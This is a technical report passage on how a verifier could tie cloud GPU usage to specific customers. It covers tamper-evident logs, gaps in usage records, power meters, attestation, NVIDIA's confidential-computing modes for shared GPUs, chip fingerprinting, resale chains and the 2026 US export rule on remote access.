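In a hash chain, each record includes the hash of the one before it:

*h*ᵢ = H(*r*ᵢ ‖ *h*ᵢ₋₁)

where *r*ᵢ is the content of record *i*. Suppose P changes the account in record 300 after V opens an investigation. The hash of record 300 changes and no longer matches the copy in record 301, so P has to rewrite record 301 and everything after it. P has its own signing key and could do this in seconds. V can detect the change only by comparing the new chain with a later hash that V, or somebody else outside P's control, already holds.

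Cutting records off the end is even easier, because what remains is still a valid chain. *BioFirewall* (2026), a system that screens AI agents' work in biology, can therefore check its log against a hash and a record count kept elsewhere. *CATP* (2026), a system for authorising and auditing AI agents, tests such cuts on a log of 600 entries, with checkpoints saved at entries 200 and 400. The log passes the local check whether it is cut to 550 entries or to 350. An auditor who has the checkpoint at entry 400 detects only the cut to 350. If V collected a checkpoint every hour, P could delete at most the last hour's records without V noticing.

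A long chain is slow to check because the auditor has to process every record between two checkpoints. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) replaces the chain with a tree. The records are the leaves, and each node above them contains a hash of the two nodes below it. The hash at the top, called the root, therefore depends on every record. The logger signs a new root, called a commitment, each time it adds a record.

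Auditors can demand two kinds of proof. A membership proof shows that a record is in the log. The logger sends the record and the neighbouring hashes on the way up the tree, and the auditor recomputes the root. An incremental proof shows that a newer commitment covers the same early records as an older one. The logger sends enough of the tree for the auditor to compute both roots. In a log of 80 million events, a membership proof was 3 kilobytes, compared with 800 megabytes for a hash chain.

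The prototype added 1,750 events per second on one processor core. A provider writing one record per hour for each of 100,000 servers would write about 28 records per second, so speed shouldn't be an obstacle.

Someone must check the logger for this to work, but nobody has to trust it. Crosby and Wallach assume that at least one auditor is honest and that auditors compare the commitments they receive. Otherwise P could show one log to A and another to V, each internally consistent. Crosby and Wallach also acknowledge that a malicious client "could insert garbage". The log preserves whatever P enters, so if P writes that A held the server while C held it, the log protects the false record as well as it would a true one.

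Lin and Zhang make a similar division. In their market, signed envelopes and receipts show that both sides acknowledged a job, an append-only log shows that nobody rewrote the history, and audits test whether the GPU's owner ran the agreed model. They note that none of these can replace another. Answering V's question about the end user would require another kind of check.

### The missing 360 GPU-hours

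P's server has eight GPUs, so it provides 8 × 24 × 30 = 5,760 GPU-hours in 30 days. Suppose the signed records cover 5,400. The missing 360, or 6.25 percent, equal 45 hours of the whole server's time. The server may have been idle, or C may have used it without a record. The sequence numbers don't show which happened, because they can run from 1 to 675 without a break while the times skip 45 hours.

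Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves that signatures and hash chains can't settle whether a log is complete. Suppose P's server was idle for 45 hours in one possible month, while in another C used it for those hours and P recorded nothing. The log is identical in both months, so any rule based only on the log must give the same verdict for both. "Complete" would be wrong in the second month and "incomplete" would be wrong in the first, so the only sound verdict is "undecidable".

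Zhao's remedy is a second record from a writer outside the audited party's control. Zhao cites an experiment on the software that runs AI agents. The software's own hash chain flagged none of 28 inserted omissions and fabrications, while a log kept outside the software flagged all 28. P's records can serve as the second record if V suspects only A, but if V also suspects P, the second record has to come from another source.

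V could start by requiring a record for every hour, including idle hours. P would then have to sign 720 records, 45 of them marked idle. These records don't prove that the server was idle, but P could no longer hide C by writing nothing. It would have to sign 45 false statements, which is riskier.

#### Counters

A counter on each chip could measure activity during the gaps. The session records would include its readings at the start and end of each session, *s*ᵢ and *e*ᵢ. If the counter reads *c*₀ at the beginning of the month and *c*₁ at the end, the activity outside recorded sessions is

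*u* = (*c*₁ − *c*₀) − Σ(*e*ᵢ − *s*ᵢ)

Suppose the counters measure hours of activity and *u* totals 40 GPU-hours across the eight chips. Then 320 of the missing 360 GPU-hours were idle, and P has to explain the other 40, which may have been harmless activity such as hardware tests.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) lists quantities that a chip could count, including arithmetic operations, data transfers, energy and clock cycles. It cites an argument that clock cycles are the best single choice because they are fairly easy to track and harder to tamper with. It also describes licences that unlock a fixed amount of work on a specific chip, after which the chip stops or slows down. The number of licences issued would limit the total work P could do, recorded or not.

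These counters would need protection that current GPUs lack. Ansari describes one proposal to spread many small security blocks across the chip. The blocks, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors, reduce a usage allowance as the chip works. Having many blocks provides redundancy, but no single tamper-proof boundary encloses them. A separate guarantee processor is easier to enclose but creates a single point of failure.

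#### Power meters

Electricity meters don't require new chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests putting a meter on the power unit connected to each server, with tamper-evident packaging and video cameras to deter interference.

Hourly meter readings are much more useful to V than a monthly total. Suppose each GPU draws 100 watts when idle and 600 when working. The missing 360 GPU-hours would use 36 kilowatt-hours if the server was idle and 216 if it was busy, a difference of 180. The recorded sessions would use about 3,240. A 10 percent error in V's estimate for those sessions would be 324 kilowatt-hours, enough to hide that difference in a monthly total. With hourly readings, V only has to tell whether the eight GPUs drew 0.8 or 4.8 kilowatts in each missing hour, which is possible even with a poor meter.

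#### Attestation at random times

V could also require P to run an approved idle program on the server whenever nobody is using it, and ask for attestation at random times. If C's virtual machine has the GPUs when a request arrives, the virtual machine's CPU report won't match the idle program. If requests average one per hour, an unrecorded session of *t* hours goes undetected with probability *e*⁻ᵗ, or 37 percent for one hour and 5 percent for three. C would be very unlikely to get through 45 hours undetected, however it divided them up. P might try to start the idle program when a request arrives, but the GPUs wipe their memory when they change virtual machines, so C would lose whatever its job had stored there. The check still depends on V's defences against relays.

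Monfared and colleagues propose a test that needs no trusted hardware. The verifier sends the GPU a computation, such as a large matrix multiplication, and measures how long the answer takes. If C's job is occupying the GPU, the answer should arrive late. They describe the results as heuristic indicators, not proofs. Running the test also uses power.

#### Hidden use inside recorded hours

All these methods concern the missing 360 GPU-hours, but C could also work within the 5,400 that P recorded, for instance with a lent key. V could then try compute accounting. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a method in which an operator adds up its declared uses that a verifier has checked and compares the total with what the chips could have done. If the remainder is too small for a forbidden training run, the operator has probably not carried one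 out.

The comparison is imprecise because chips often repeat operations to save memory. An operator might honestly declare a run of 10²⁵ operations when the chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵. An operator could also exploit this uncertainty. If V expects A's declared job to take ten hours and better software finishes it in eight, the operator can give C the other two hours while the server still seems to be doing A's work.

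Lin and Zhang offer a way to choose records for closer inspection. They select a receipt *R* for audit if

H(label ‖ H(*R*) ‖ *ρ*) / 2²⁵⁶ < *p*

where *p* is the published audit rate and *ρ* is a public random value that appears only after the deadline for logging the receipt. Anyone can check the selection, and nobody can predict it. At a rate of 5 percent, V would inspect about 34 of the server's 675 records, and A couldn't prepare only those 34 in advance. The method can't select a record that doesn't exist, so V would still have to pursue the gaps separately.

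### Earlier meters inside protected hardware

Well before governments wanted to know who used AI chips, researchers built meters for billing that both a cloud provider and its customer could trust. *S-FaaS* (Alder, Asokan and colleagues, 2018) metered short functions that customers upload to a cloud and pay for by use. The functions ran in enclaves created with SGX, an older Intel technology that isolates part of a program from the rest of the machine.

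An enclave had no reliable clock for timing a function, so S-FaaS made one from two threads on the same processor core. A worker thread ran the function while a timer thread counted ticks, each a fixed number of processor cycles. The timer thread also checked a marker in memory that the processor overwrites whenever the operating system interrupts the worker. An interruption cancelled the current tick, so the provider couldn't charge for time when the function was paused.

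The enclave then signed the running time, memory use and network traffic, together with a tag supplied by the function. The tag could be a hash of the client's access key, which let the customer check that each charge came from a real request. Such a tag is much like an account field in a signed usage record. Across five benchmark programs, the metering added 5.3 percent to the running time, or 6.3 percent with encryption and a signed receipt.

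*AccTEE* (Goltzsche, Nieke and colleagues, 2019) counts instructions instead of time. It adds code to the customer's program that increases a counter after each block of instructions, with larger weights for slower ones. The program runs in WebAssembly, a portable format that keeps the program from changing the counter, inside an SGX enclave that keeps the provider from changing it. Counting increased running time by 4 percent on average over 29 benchmark programs and by at most 10 percent in any test. The protection slowed the programs much more, making them take roughly twice as long in the enclave as they did natively.

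Goltzsche and colleagues objected that S-FaaS uses a second thread just to keep time and works only for single-threaded programs. They also found that *VeriCount*, an earlier SGX meter with an average overhead of 3.62 percent, relied on a clock that the provider could delay to inflate the bill.

Later work deals with several parties sharing a machine. *Stockade* (2021) uses a neutral monitoring enclave to account for file and network use. *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (2026) uses WebAssembly to protect parties that share a confidential virtual machine from one another, but does not cover metering.

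S-FaaS and AccTEE measure work on a CPU, so V couldn't use them for GPUs without a new design. Both are also designed for a provider that wants to overcharge. Alder and colleagues accept that the provider can make S-FaaS undercount by interrupting the timer, because this only reduces the provider's own income. But if P were hiding C, it would want to undercount. AccTEE's counter is harder to slow down because it is part of the program, but P could run C's program outside the enclave, where nothing would count its work.

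### Lucid Computing's testbed

Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes an attempt to combine several of these signals on working GPUs. The company plans to fit equipment to two servers with eight H100s each at a government-funded research institute, to test claims about where the computing takes place, how the chips are used and which model is loaded.

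A customer's job comes with a signed manifest describing the work. A small management board starts before the rest of the server, checks the firmware and signs power readings. The CPU and GPUs attest to the software and the model, while a programmable network card reports on traffic without copying its contents. A separate computer in the cluster, called the Assurance Node, compares this evidence with the manifest and issues a receipt that is chained to the previous one. A manifest describing light inference work should conflict with power readings that suggest a large training run.

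The institute will try to defeat the system, using methods such as false attestations, manipulated power readings and hidden network channels. It sets its own test plan, which Lucid Computing doesn't see in advance, and the results are to be published even if they are bad. One target is an error of at most 10 percent when estimating computation from power. Others include detecting relocated GPUs and traffic above an agreed limit.

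This is the company's own account of an 18-month project that is just starting, and it includes no test results. Lucid Computing acknowledges that 16 GPUs are not a frontier cluster and that it doesn't know how to scale the equipment to 100,000 chips. The system also can't verify anything about chips unless the operator has declared them and fitted them with the equipment.

None of the three claims concerns who the customer is, though a manifest could include an account. The company already attaches an identity to attestation in another product, where each AI agent puts its email address and workspace identifier in the report data when it starts in a protected environment. V would still need P's records to connect these to a company, as with any report data.

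### Using the records in an investigation

Suppose V learns in July that C has released a model it probably trained in March. Without session records, V has only answered nonces and an order that A signed before the job began. Session records would let V establish that A's account held the same eight GPUs for 19 days, running software with the same hash throughout. V could also check that no other account has a record for those chips in that period.

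V can then ask A for the software. A can't substitute a harmless program, because its hash wouldn't match the one in the records. If investigators find the training code on C's computers and its hash matches the recorded one, they have strong evidence that A's account ran C's code. A failed match would prove little, since C may have edited the code after March.

The records are also useful against P. By July, V has held the March commitments for months, so P can't replace A's account with another or invent a maintenance period without V noticing. If the power readings show the server at full load during hours that P marked idle, P has signed a false statement. Zhao points out that one authenticated exception can disprove a claim about a whole period, whereas confirming the claim requires evidence about every event in it. V is therefore much more likely to catch P in a particular lie than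 to prove that the month's records are complete.

This only works if P keeps the full attestation reports and A keeps its software, because nobody can reconstruct them from their hashes. Lin and Zhang's market deletes inputs once a buyer can no longer challenge a job, to protect privacy. An investigation might begin a year later, so V would need a much longer retention period. In the meantime, V could hold only the hashes and leave the files with P and A.

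## Chips that are split, shared or virtualized

In the examples so far, A rents a whole server, so each GPU identifier belongs to one account at a time. Many customers rent less than that. A provider can partition a GPU, let several virtual machines take turns on it, or sell only the outputs of a model it runs. However many customers share a GPU, it has one attestation key, and its report describes the whole chip. V therefore has to know how P shares a GPU before it can infer anything about a customer from the report.

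### Whole GPUs

In GPU passthrough, the provider assigns an entire physical GPU to one virtual machine. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains that only the driver inside that virtual machine can then use the GPU. One tenant therefore has everything that the attestation report covers. The H100 and H200 belong to NVIDIA's Hopper generation of chips, and the B200 belongs to its Blackwell generation.

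P and the tenant can both request a report, but at different times. Nertney and Mandakolathur recommend that the host attest its hardware before it creates any virtual machines, and that the tenant repeat the check after receiving its virtual machine. Once the tenant has the GPU, requests normally go through the tenant's driver, so V depends on the tenant to deliver V's nonce.

The driver does not run jobs until a "ready" setting is on. NVIDIA's attestation software normally turns it on after a successful check, but users can also do so by hand, as NVIDIA (2025) explains in its August release notes. A running job therefore doesn't prove that anyone checked the GPU.

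According to NVIDIA's operations guide for confidential computing (2025), once the driver and the GPU have set up their encrypted channel, the GPU won't start a second one until it has been wiped by a reset. This would make the channel fingerprint suggested earlier more useful. If V received the same fingerprint at ten and at eleven, it would know that the GPU hadn't served another virtual machine in between. But C could still have logged in to the same virtual machine.

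In NVIDIA's single-GPU mode, a confidential virtual machine gets at most one GPU. Since August 2025, one server has been able to host several such machines, so P could rent a server's eight GPUs to eight companies. V would then need P to list customers by GPU, not by server.

Large training jobs need several GPUs that can exchange data. Hopper's multi-GPU mode, Protected PCIe, passes all eight GPUs and the four switches between them to one virtual machine. It encrypts traffic between the CPU and the GPUs but not traffic among the GPUs. Blackwell's version encrypts both and allows up to eight GPUs. Each GPU still produces its own report. Because the Hopper mode only works with all eight GPUs assigned together, V should be suspicious if a tenant in that mode can produce only seven reports.

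The newest systems are larger. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes a rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, that protects 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs as a single unit. It also covers bare-metal rentals, where NVIDIA says the tenant controls the host and all its software. Such a tenant could divide up the GPUs without telling P.

### Partitions and time slices

NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU feature (MIG) splits one GPU into up to seven hardware partitions. Each has its own memory, cache and computing cores, and programs can use it as if it were a separate GPU. In NVIDIA's example, an administrator could divide a GB200's GPU into two partitions with 93 gigabytes of memory each, four with 46 or seven with 23. The administrator can change the division at any time, for instance to run seven small jobs during the day and one large job at night.

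A virtual GPU (vGPU) is a share of a physical GPU that the provider's software assigns to a virtual machine. According to NVIDIA, each vGPU keeps a fixed amount of the GPU's memory until the provider deletes the vGPU. With time-slicing, virtual machines take turns on the same computing cores. On some chips, according to NVIDIA, several virtual machines can also take turns on a single partition, so one GPU could have more than seven tenants.

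Time slicing is especially awkward for V because the GPU may switch tenants many times in the five minutes V allows for an answer, and the report looks the same whoever is using the cores. Only the provider's scheduling software has information about who used them and for how long.

### Containers and hosted models

A container packages a program with the files it needs. Companies often run containers on a shared cluster, where a program called Kubernetes assigns each one to a machine. Ordinary containers on the same machine share one operating-system kernel, so hardware attestation can describe the machine but can't distinguish one container's user from another's.

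NVIDIA's Confidential Containers design puts each pod, a small group of containers that Kubernetes schedules together, in its own confidential virtual machine. The virtual machine receives whole GPUs by passthrough. A CPU report can cover the pod's virtual machine, and software in the pod can request the GPU's report. The customer can require both reports before releasing a secret.

This gives V almost as much evidence as an ordinary confidential virtual machine does. But a pod may run for only 20 minutes, so hourly challenges could miss it. Also, the account with P belongs to the cluster's operator, who may have let another company submit the pod.

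Users of a hosted model have even less control over the machine, since they only send prompts through an API and receive answers. The tenant is the company that runs the service. It can request reports on its own virtual machines and GPUs, and it may let users check them too, perhaps through an attested connection like the ones described earlier. NVIDIA lists Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which runs AI models for Apple's devices, among the projects due to use its confidential GPUs.

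Users can learn from such a report which software will handle their data, but V learns nothing from it about the users, because their accounts exist only in the service's own software. V could approve a version of that software that signs a record of the user's account with each request. The attestation would then cover the program that wrote the record, but V would still rely on the service to check who its users were.

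### Which modes support confidential computing

NVIDIA's product page for MIG advertises confidential partitions on Hopper and Blackwell GPUs, which it describes as "securely isolating each instance with confidential computing". It lists seven "secure tenants" per GPU for four Blackwell systems. If these partitions were available, each of P's small customers could have one.

NVIDIA's technical documentation contradicts the product page. The operations guide, first released in November 2025, lists MIG among the features that confidential computing does not support, along with Multi-Process Service, which lets several programs use a GPU at once. *Supported Platforms*, the hardware list for Confidential Containers, lists only single-GPU and multi-GPU passthrough. The *Release Notes* for version 1.1.0 add the HGX B300 system and a 2026 edition of the Ubuntu operating system, but no partitions.

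In *MIG + Confidential Computing*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a user reported that partitioning worked until they turned on confidential computing. The reply was that the combination was "not currently supported". In another thread, *Multi-Tenant Support in NVIDIA Confidential Computing (CC) on a Single GPU*, a user pointed out that NVIDIA's first white paper had shown several confidential tenants on one GPU, but a later one did not. Another user thought the hardware might support it, but nobody in the thread had made it work.

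V should rely on the technical documentation here, because it describes what customers can deploy. The product page may refer to something the hardware could do with future software, but NVIDIA doesn't explain the difference. NVIDIA has described features as available before its software supported them. In August 2025, Nertney and Mandakolathur listed multi-GPU passthrough on Blackwell as currently supported, but that month's release notes included only single-GPU passthrough for those chips. The later hardware list includes the multi-GPU mode for the B200, so confidential partitions may eventually be supported too.

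NVIDIA's documentation covers virtual GPUs in less detail. The *Platform Support* notes for an early version of Confidential Containers exclude both virtual GPUs and multi-GPU passthrough. The general release added support for multi-GPU passthrough but not for virtual GPUs.

A smaller conflict concerns how whole GPUs are assigned. *Supported Platforms* requires all the GPUs on a server to go to one confidential virtual machine, even in single-GPU mode, but NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for version 1.0.0 require this only in multi-GPU mode. The release notes are probably right, because Kata Containers' *NVIDIA GPU passthrough and Kata QEMU*, a guide to software that the design uses, describes single-GPU mode as one physical GPU per pod. Either way, P must put every GPU on the server into confidential mode, so it can't reserve a few for ordinary customers.

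### A separate binding for each partition

A partitioned GPU could give V better evidence if it presented each partition as a separate device. The Trusted Execution Environment (TEE) Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP) might allow this. It is an extension to PCI Express (PCIe), the standard connection between a computer's processor and its add-in cards.

In the modes that NVIDIA's release notes list as supported, a GPU can't read a confidential virtual machine's protected memory, so the two exchange encrypted data through a "bounce buffer", an area of memory that both can access. With TDISP, the virtual machine checks the device and then lets it use protected memory directly. A companion standard, Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE), protects the data on the connection between them.

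TDISP assigns device interfaces, not necessarily whole devices. An interface can be a virtual function, one of several logical devices that a single card presents to the host. If NVIDIA gave each partition its own virtual function and supported TDISP for it, P could assign partition four like this:

1. P's host assigns the interface for partition four to A's virtual machine.
2. The GPU locks the interface's settings, so that the host can't change them unnoticed.
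3. A's virtual machine gets the GPU's attestation report and a description of the locked interface.
4. If both are acceptable, the virtual machine starts the interface and gives it access to protected memory.
5. The virtual machine includes a hash of the interface description in its CPU report.

TDISP covers the first four steps, and the fifth is added for V's benefit. In the account-bound challenge described earlier, the nonce and the hash of the virtual machine's public key already fill the 64 bytes of report data, so the virtual machine would have to hash its public key and the interface description together.

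V could then check that one virtual machine held both the key and partition four, as long as approved software in the virtual machine had filled in the report data accurately. V wouldn't have to rely on P to say which partition the machine used, only whose account the key belonged to.

This is some way off. The GPU and the CPU must both support TDISP, and any PCIe switch between them must pass the encrypted traffic. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe TDISP as an alternative for Blackwell in one part of their white paper and as a future option in another. The release notes from the same month list only modes that use a bounce buffer. NVIDIA's white paper also discusses TDISP only for whole GPUs.

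### One GPU with seven tenants

Suppose P cuts one GPU into seven partitions and rents each to a different company, with an account and a KYC file for each. A is the fourth tenant. Suppose also that NVIDIA has made confidential computing work on partitions, giving each tenant its own confidential virtual machine, but that the GPU's report is the same as it is now.

None of the 31 claims in NVIDIA's token identifies a partition, so reports requested by the seven tenants would differ only in their nonces and signatures.

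#### The nonce

V can conclude from the account-bound nonce only that somebody who could reach this GPU passed it the nonce within the last five minutes. That could be A, tenant five or P. A might have ended its rental a week ago and asked tenant five to answer.

A CPU report for the same challenge helps a little because it shows that a particular virtual machine answered. It doesn't show that the virtual machine uses partition four or any other part of the GPU. Only P's software controls and records that assignment.

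Sharing also weakens the check for two accounts that claim the same GPU at once. Seven accounts can truthfully claim this GPU, so only an eighth would look suspicious. If P had only five real tenants, it could add two fictitious ones without contradicting the GPU's report.

#### The workload key

All seven tenants' signed orders can name the same GPU, so A would have to add a partition number to its order, and P's scheduler would have to enforce it. P could still run A's job in partition five, and the GPU's report would look the same.

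Key release works better on shared chips because it depends on the virtual machine. If A's key service encrypts a model's decryption key for A's virtual machine alone, tenant five can't read the key, no matter how P has divided the GPU. V can use this to establish where the key went, but not what else ran in partition four.

#### The session record

A session record would need two more fields, for the partition's number and size. P would sign a statement such as "account four held partition four from ten to eleven o'clock". This is the only one of the three mechanisms that directly identifies A's partition, but it depends entirely on P being truthful. V can check that the seven records for an hour don't overlap or add up to more than one GPU.

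The number of records would also grow. Suppose P splits each of the server's eight GPUs into seven partitions for 12 hours a day and leaves the GPUs whole for the other 12. If P kept a separate record for each tenant's hour on each GPU, it would write 8 × (7 × 12 + 12) = 768 records a day, instead of 24 for a server with one tenant. That is still very little data, but V would have far more tenants to match with KYC files.

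Physical measurements are less useful for checking these records than for checking a whole server's. With the earlier power figures, one partition might account for about 70 watts of the 500-watt difference between an idle GPU and a busy one. V can't determine from a power meter whether tenant four or tenant five used those 70 watts. Performance counters could help, but Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that NVIDIA disables them in full confidential mode because they might reveal what a tenant is doing.

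### The result for each mode

The table shows how much V can establish from each arrangement. "P's records" means that V has to take P's word for the connection.

| How the tenant gets the GPU | Does NVIDIA's technical documentation support confidential computing? | What the attestation covers | Who can request it | What V can connect to an account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One whole GPU in one virtual machine | Yes | The GPU, with a CPU report for the virtual machine | P before assignment, the tenant afterwards | The GPU, through P's records |
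| Several whole GPUs in one virtual machine | Yes, on listed systems | Each GPU separately, with a CPU report for the virtual machine | P before assignment, the tenant afterwards | All the GPUs, through P's records |
| Hardware partition | No | The whole GPU, not the partition | P, and the tenant only if P's software allows it | The GPU; the partition only through P's records |
| Time-sliced virtual GPU | Not among the supported modes | The whole GPU, not the time slice | P, and the tenant only if P's software allows it | The GPU; the hours of use only through P's scheduler |
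| Ordinary container on a shared cluster | No | At most the machine | Whoever controls the machine | The cluster operator's account |
| Confidential container | Yes, with whole GPUs | The GPU, with a CPU report for the pod's virtual machine | Software in the pod | The cluster operator's account; the pod's user only through the operator's records |
| Hosted model | Yes, if the service uses whole GPUs | The service's virtual machine and GPUs | The service, and users if it lets them | The service's account, not its users' |

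V could avoid much of the difficulty by requiring whole GPUs for any customer whose identity matters. A seventh of a GPU is little use for training a large model, and C would need 56 partitions to match A's server. But C could rent them through many accounts, each too small for P to examine closely. A rule that exempted partitions would also need a way to find accounts that work together.

### Recognising a chip without its signing key

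Everything in the table depends on keys inside the hardware. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, point out that NVIDIA doesn't design its confidential computing to withstand advanced physical attacks. An operator with the right laboratory equipment might extract a GPU's key, move the GPU elsewhere and have another computer answer challenges in its place. The paper proposes recognising the chip by small manufacturing differences.

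The program makes the GPU's streaming multiprocessors, its main processing units, race to increase a shared counter. The order in which they reach the counter varies from chip to chip. The verifier supplies a number, called a seed, that determines which threads take part and how long each one waits, so each seed produces a different fingerprint. The verifier records fingerprints for many seeds before the chip is sold. It later uses each seed only once, so an old answer is useless.

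Tee and Happel tested 24 rented H200s with two seeds and ten runs per seed, for a total of 480 runs. For each GPU and seed, they registered eight runs as fingerprints and tried to match the other two. A single run identified the right GPU 98.8 percent of the time. Using the better match from two runs raised this to 100 percent (95 percent confidence interval: 98.5 to 100).

This is promising, but the test always chose the closest match among 24 registered GPUs, so an unregistered substitute would also be matched to one of them. V would therefore have to set a limit on how much a fingerprint may differ, and some runs on the same GPU differed a lot. Tee and Happel also leave open whether fingerprints stay stable as a chip ages, is moved or changes temperature.

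Timing is another problem if V wants to use the answer to locate the chip. Each run takes about 2.9 seconds, so an operator who made the program 1 percent faster would gain about 29 milliseconds, enough for a signal to travel roughly 2,900 kilometres through optical fibre and back. Tee and Happel recognise that an operator might speed up the program or simulate the chip, and suggest keeping many different fingerprinting programs in reserve.

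In *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, Alpay and Alpay (2026) measure how long each of a GPU's streaming multiprocessors takes to read different regions of memory. Any tenant who can run a program on the GPU can do this, even on GPU models that offer no attestation. A small certificate contains a summary of the measurements, the program's hash and evidence about the network, and a verifier can check it without a GPU.

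Alpay and Alpay worked with five rented GPUs, all different models. On one of them, they repeated the measurement 358 times over six hours under heavy load, and the typical variation was only 0.09 clock cycles. Their test of identity was much smaller, comparing an RTX 5090 with an RTX PRO 6000. It assigned every processing unit's measurements to the correct chip. Two different products should be fairly easy to tell apart, and they acknowledge that this result doesn't show the method can separate two chips of the same model.

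*Non-Uniform L2 Cache Latency Across the Streaming Multiprocessors of an NVIDIA L40* (2026) partly fills that gap with a similar measurement. It compares two L40s whose average delays were almost identical, at 277.5 and 277.8 cycles. The pattern of delays across their processing units differed enough for a classifier to tell them apart every time. The likely causes are manufacturing variation and differences in which two of the 144 units NVIDIA disables on each chip. Two chips are far too few to show that every L40 has a unique pattern.

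The certificates can also reveal a false claim about a GPU's model or location. The H200's processing units split into two groups of 66 by which half of the cache they reach faster, while the older V100 shows no such split. For the B200, Alpay and Alpay timed signals from 169 internet measurement points. After discarding one impossible reading, they placed the GPU within 44 kilometres of its stated data centre and ruled out all 11 false locations they tried.

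They argue that a fingerprint also helps against relays, because a machine near the claimed location wouldn't have the registered chip's pattern. But a stable pattern is easier to copy. Someone who had recorded it could replay it from the nearby machine, unless the verifier asked for something new each time, as Tee and Happel do with their seeds.

Both methods identify the chip but not the tenant using it. V could use them to confirm that A's GPU was still in P's data centre, or to detect that a GPU report was signed with a key stolen from a different chip. On a partitioned GPU, the pattern might show which part of the chip a program was using, although none of these studies tested that. But if C is using A's GPU, C can run the test and return the correct fingerprint, because the result depends only on the silicon.

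## Computing power that is resold or sublet

In the examples so far, C got its access directly from A, but the chain can be longer. One company might own the data centre, P might run servers in it, A might rent those servers to resell them, B might rent some from A, and C might be the end user. There can be ordinary business reasons for this. A reseller can rent servers by the year and rent them out by the hour, or offer technical support that P doesn't. V may still need to know about C even if all five companies are acting lawfully.

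### Where each binding stops

A binding can identify only a party whose key or account somebody has checked. P has checked A, so the chips can normally be traced only as far as A.

| Evidence | Last party it identifies | Why it goes no further |
|---|---|---|
| GPU attestation report | None, only the chip | The chip has no information about contracts |
| Data Center Execution Assurance, or a provider's list of its processors | P | P certifies its own hardware |
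| Account fields in P's tokens | A | B has no account with P |
| Account-bound nonce | A | V addresses the challenge to A's account |
| Workload key | The company that the issuer checked, usually A | A can sign jobs for others |
| Session record | A | P records its own accounts |
| A's customer file | B | B may not tell A about C |

A could extend the trail one step by checking B's identity and signing its own session records. V would then depend on A for most of the evidence about B. That evidence is weaker than P's because P runs the hardware and V can compare P's records with power readings and attestation reports from the whole site, whereas A has access only to the machines it rents.

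P could also require A to open a separate project for each of its customers. Tokens like Google's would then show a different project number for each customer's machines, and V could ask A which customer each number belonged to. But if A put C's machines in B's project, V would see nothing unusual.

### Subletting inside a virtual machine

A customer can sublet a rented server without the provider's help. For example, a customer who rents a server with eight GPUs and runs one virtual machine on it can give someone else a login, run their containers or accept their jobs through a queue. Administrators routinely do these things on computers they control.

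B's programs reach the GPUs through the same driver and encrypted channel as A's, so the GPUs can't detect the change and their reports stay the same. The CPU's launch digest also stays the same, and a new login wouldn't normally change the TDX registers that record software loaded after launch.

On an ordinary virtual machine, P's administrators could read the memory and might find B's files there, but confidential computing prevents this. P can still measure the machine's power use and traffic from outside. If A starts a second virtual machine for B, P can also see the GPUs move from one machine to the other, but both machines belong to A's account.

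### Control over shipped chips and over cloud access

Heim and Egan (2023) argued in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* that governments can control cloud access more precisely than exported chips. They were answering a question from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls.

| What a government may want to control | Shipped chips | Cloud access |
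|---|---|---|
| Which countries have access | The first destination, but not later transfers | Yes, if the provider checks its users well enough |
| Who the user is | The first buyer only | Possible, with continuing identity checks |
| What the user does | No control after the sale | Partial, because the amount of computing suggests the scale of a project |
| Changing the decision later | No control after export | The provider can restrict or stop access at any time |

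The cloud column is based on the assumption that the provider's customer is the user. When A resells, P is in much the same position as a chip exporter, because P checks the first buyer but can't directly see the later ones. Unlike an exporter, P can still switch the machines off, but this could also cut off other customers. If C is one of 200 customers who share A's servers and P can't tell which machine C is on, P may have to cut off all 200.

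Heim and Egan recognise that confidential computing can keep a provider from seeing what its customers do. They recommend measurements that a provider can make from outside, such as the hours each chip is in use and the type of cluster the customer orders. Network traffic can also help distinguish training a model from serving one. A training cluster exchanges a lot of data internally and little with the outside world, whereas a popular model sends answers to many addresses. These patterns show what kind of job is running, but they would be the same whichever company had ordered it. Logins from many places might come from a reseller's customers or from a single company's employees working from home.

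### The US rule of November 2026

Until November 2026, US export controls largely ignored remote access. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, traces this to a 2009 advisory opinion. BIS concluded then that its regulations didn't cover the supply of computing capacity through a cloud, and it confirmed this in 2014. A company that couldn't legally buy an advanced chip could therefore rent one in another country. (Some past arrangements may still be in dispute, because Morrison Foerster describes the new rule's assertions about their legality as contestable.)

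The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026, RIN 0694-AK50) requires an exporter to get a licence if it has "knowledge" that advanced chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will provide a significant volume of computing power to a covered company. Under the rule's main test, a company is covered if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, which include China. BIS reviews licence applications case by case.

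The Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company is covered, because the location of the customer's own offices doesn't matter. BIS had confirmed in June 2026 that it applies the headquarters test to chip sales this way. *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026), a law firm's alert about that guidance, advises exporters to trace each customer's ultimate beneficial owners.

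The rule covers "direct or indirect access" and computing power that a data centre provides "to or for" a covered company. C would therefore count even if it got the GPUs from B, who got them from A, but P may have no evidence that C exists.

That makes the knowledge standard important. US export regulations have long defined knowledge to include awareness that something is highly probable, which the authorities can infer if somebody consciously disregards the facts or deliberately avoids learning them. P therefore can't protect itself by refusing to ask who uses its machines. If P asks, A lies convincingly and nothing else looks wrong, P probably lacks knowledge in this sense.

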